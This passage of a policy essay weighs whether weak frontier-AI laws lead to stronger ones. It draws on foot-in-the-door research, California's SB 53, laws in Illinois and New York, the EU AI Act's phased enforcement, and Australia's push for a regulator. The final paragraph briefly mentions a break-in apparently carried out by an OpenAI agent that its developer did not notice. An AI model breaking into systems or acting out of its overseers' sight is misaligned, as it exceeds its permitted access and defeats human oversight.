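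A weak law could also make stronger rules harder to pass. Legislators can answer every new proposal by saying they have already dealt with the problem, and companies may support a weak law for that reason. Campaigners who spend time and money on a disclosure bill have less left for a treaty, unless supporting the bill takes only a signature. A weak federal law that overrides state laws could block stronger state rules outright.

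Psychologists have studied a similar idea, the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who grant a small request become more likely to grant a large one. For instance, someone who has put a small sign in a window might later agree to a billboard on the lawn. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman, Cole and colleagues, 1983) combined earlier experiments in a meta-analysis and found mixed evidence, with some effects in the opposite direction. Even a strong effect would be weak evidence about legislatures, where the members change, lobbyists respond to each vote, and a small law changes what a larger one would cost.

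The short history of frontier AI laws is also mixed. California's SB 53, a weaker successor to a bill the governor had vetoed, seems to have led one state to pass a stronger law and another to weaken its own. Illinois copied most of SB 53 and added audits. New York had passed a stricter act, then cut its penalties and dropped audits to bring it closer to California's.

EU legislators wrote both the milder first year of enforcement and the stronger enforcement that followed into the original Act. Such a schedule reduces the need for a second political victory, but later stages can still be delayed. The EU has postponed the same Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

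Australia had no frontier law to build on and went straight to proposing a regulator after one break-in. That suggests that incidents may matter more than earlier laws, and that in some cases where weak rules seem to have led to strong ones, public alarm caused both. Weak rules could still matter by bringing incidents to light sooner. An Australian reporting duty with a 72-hour deadline could have started the same debate in June, if OpenAI had noticed what its agent was doing.
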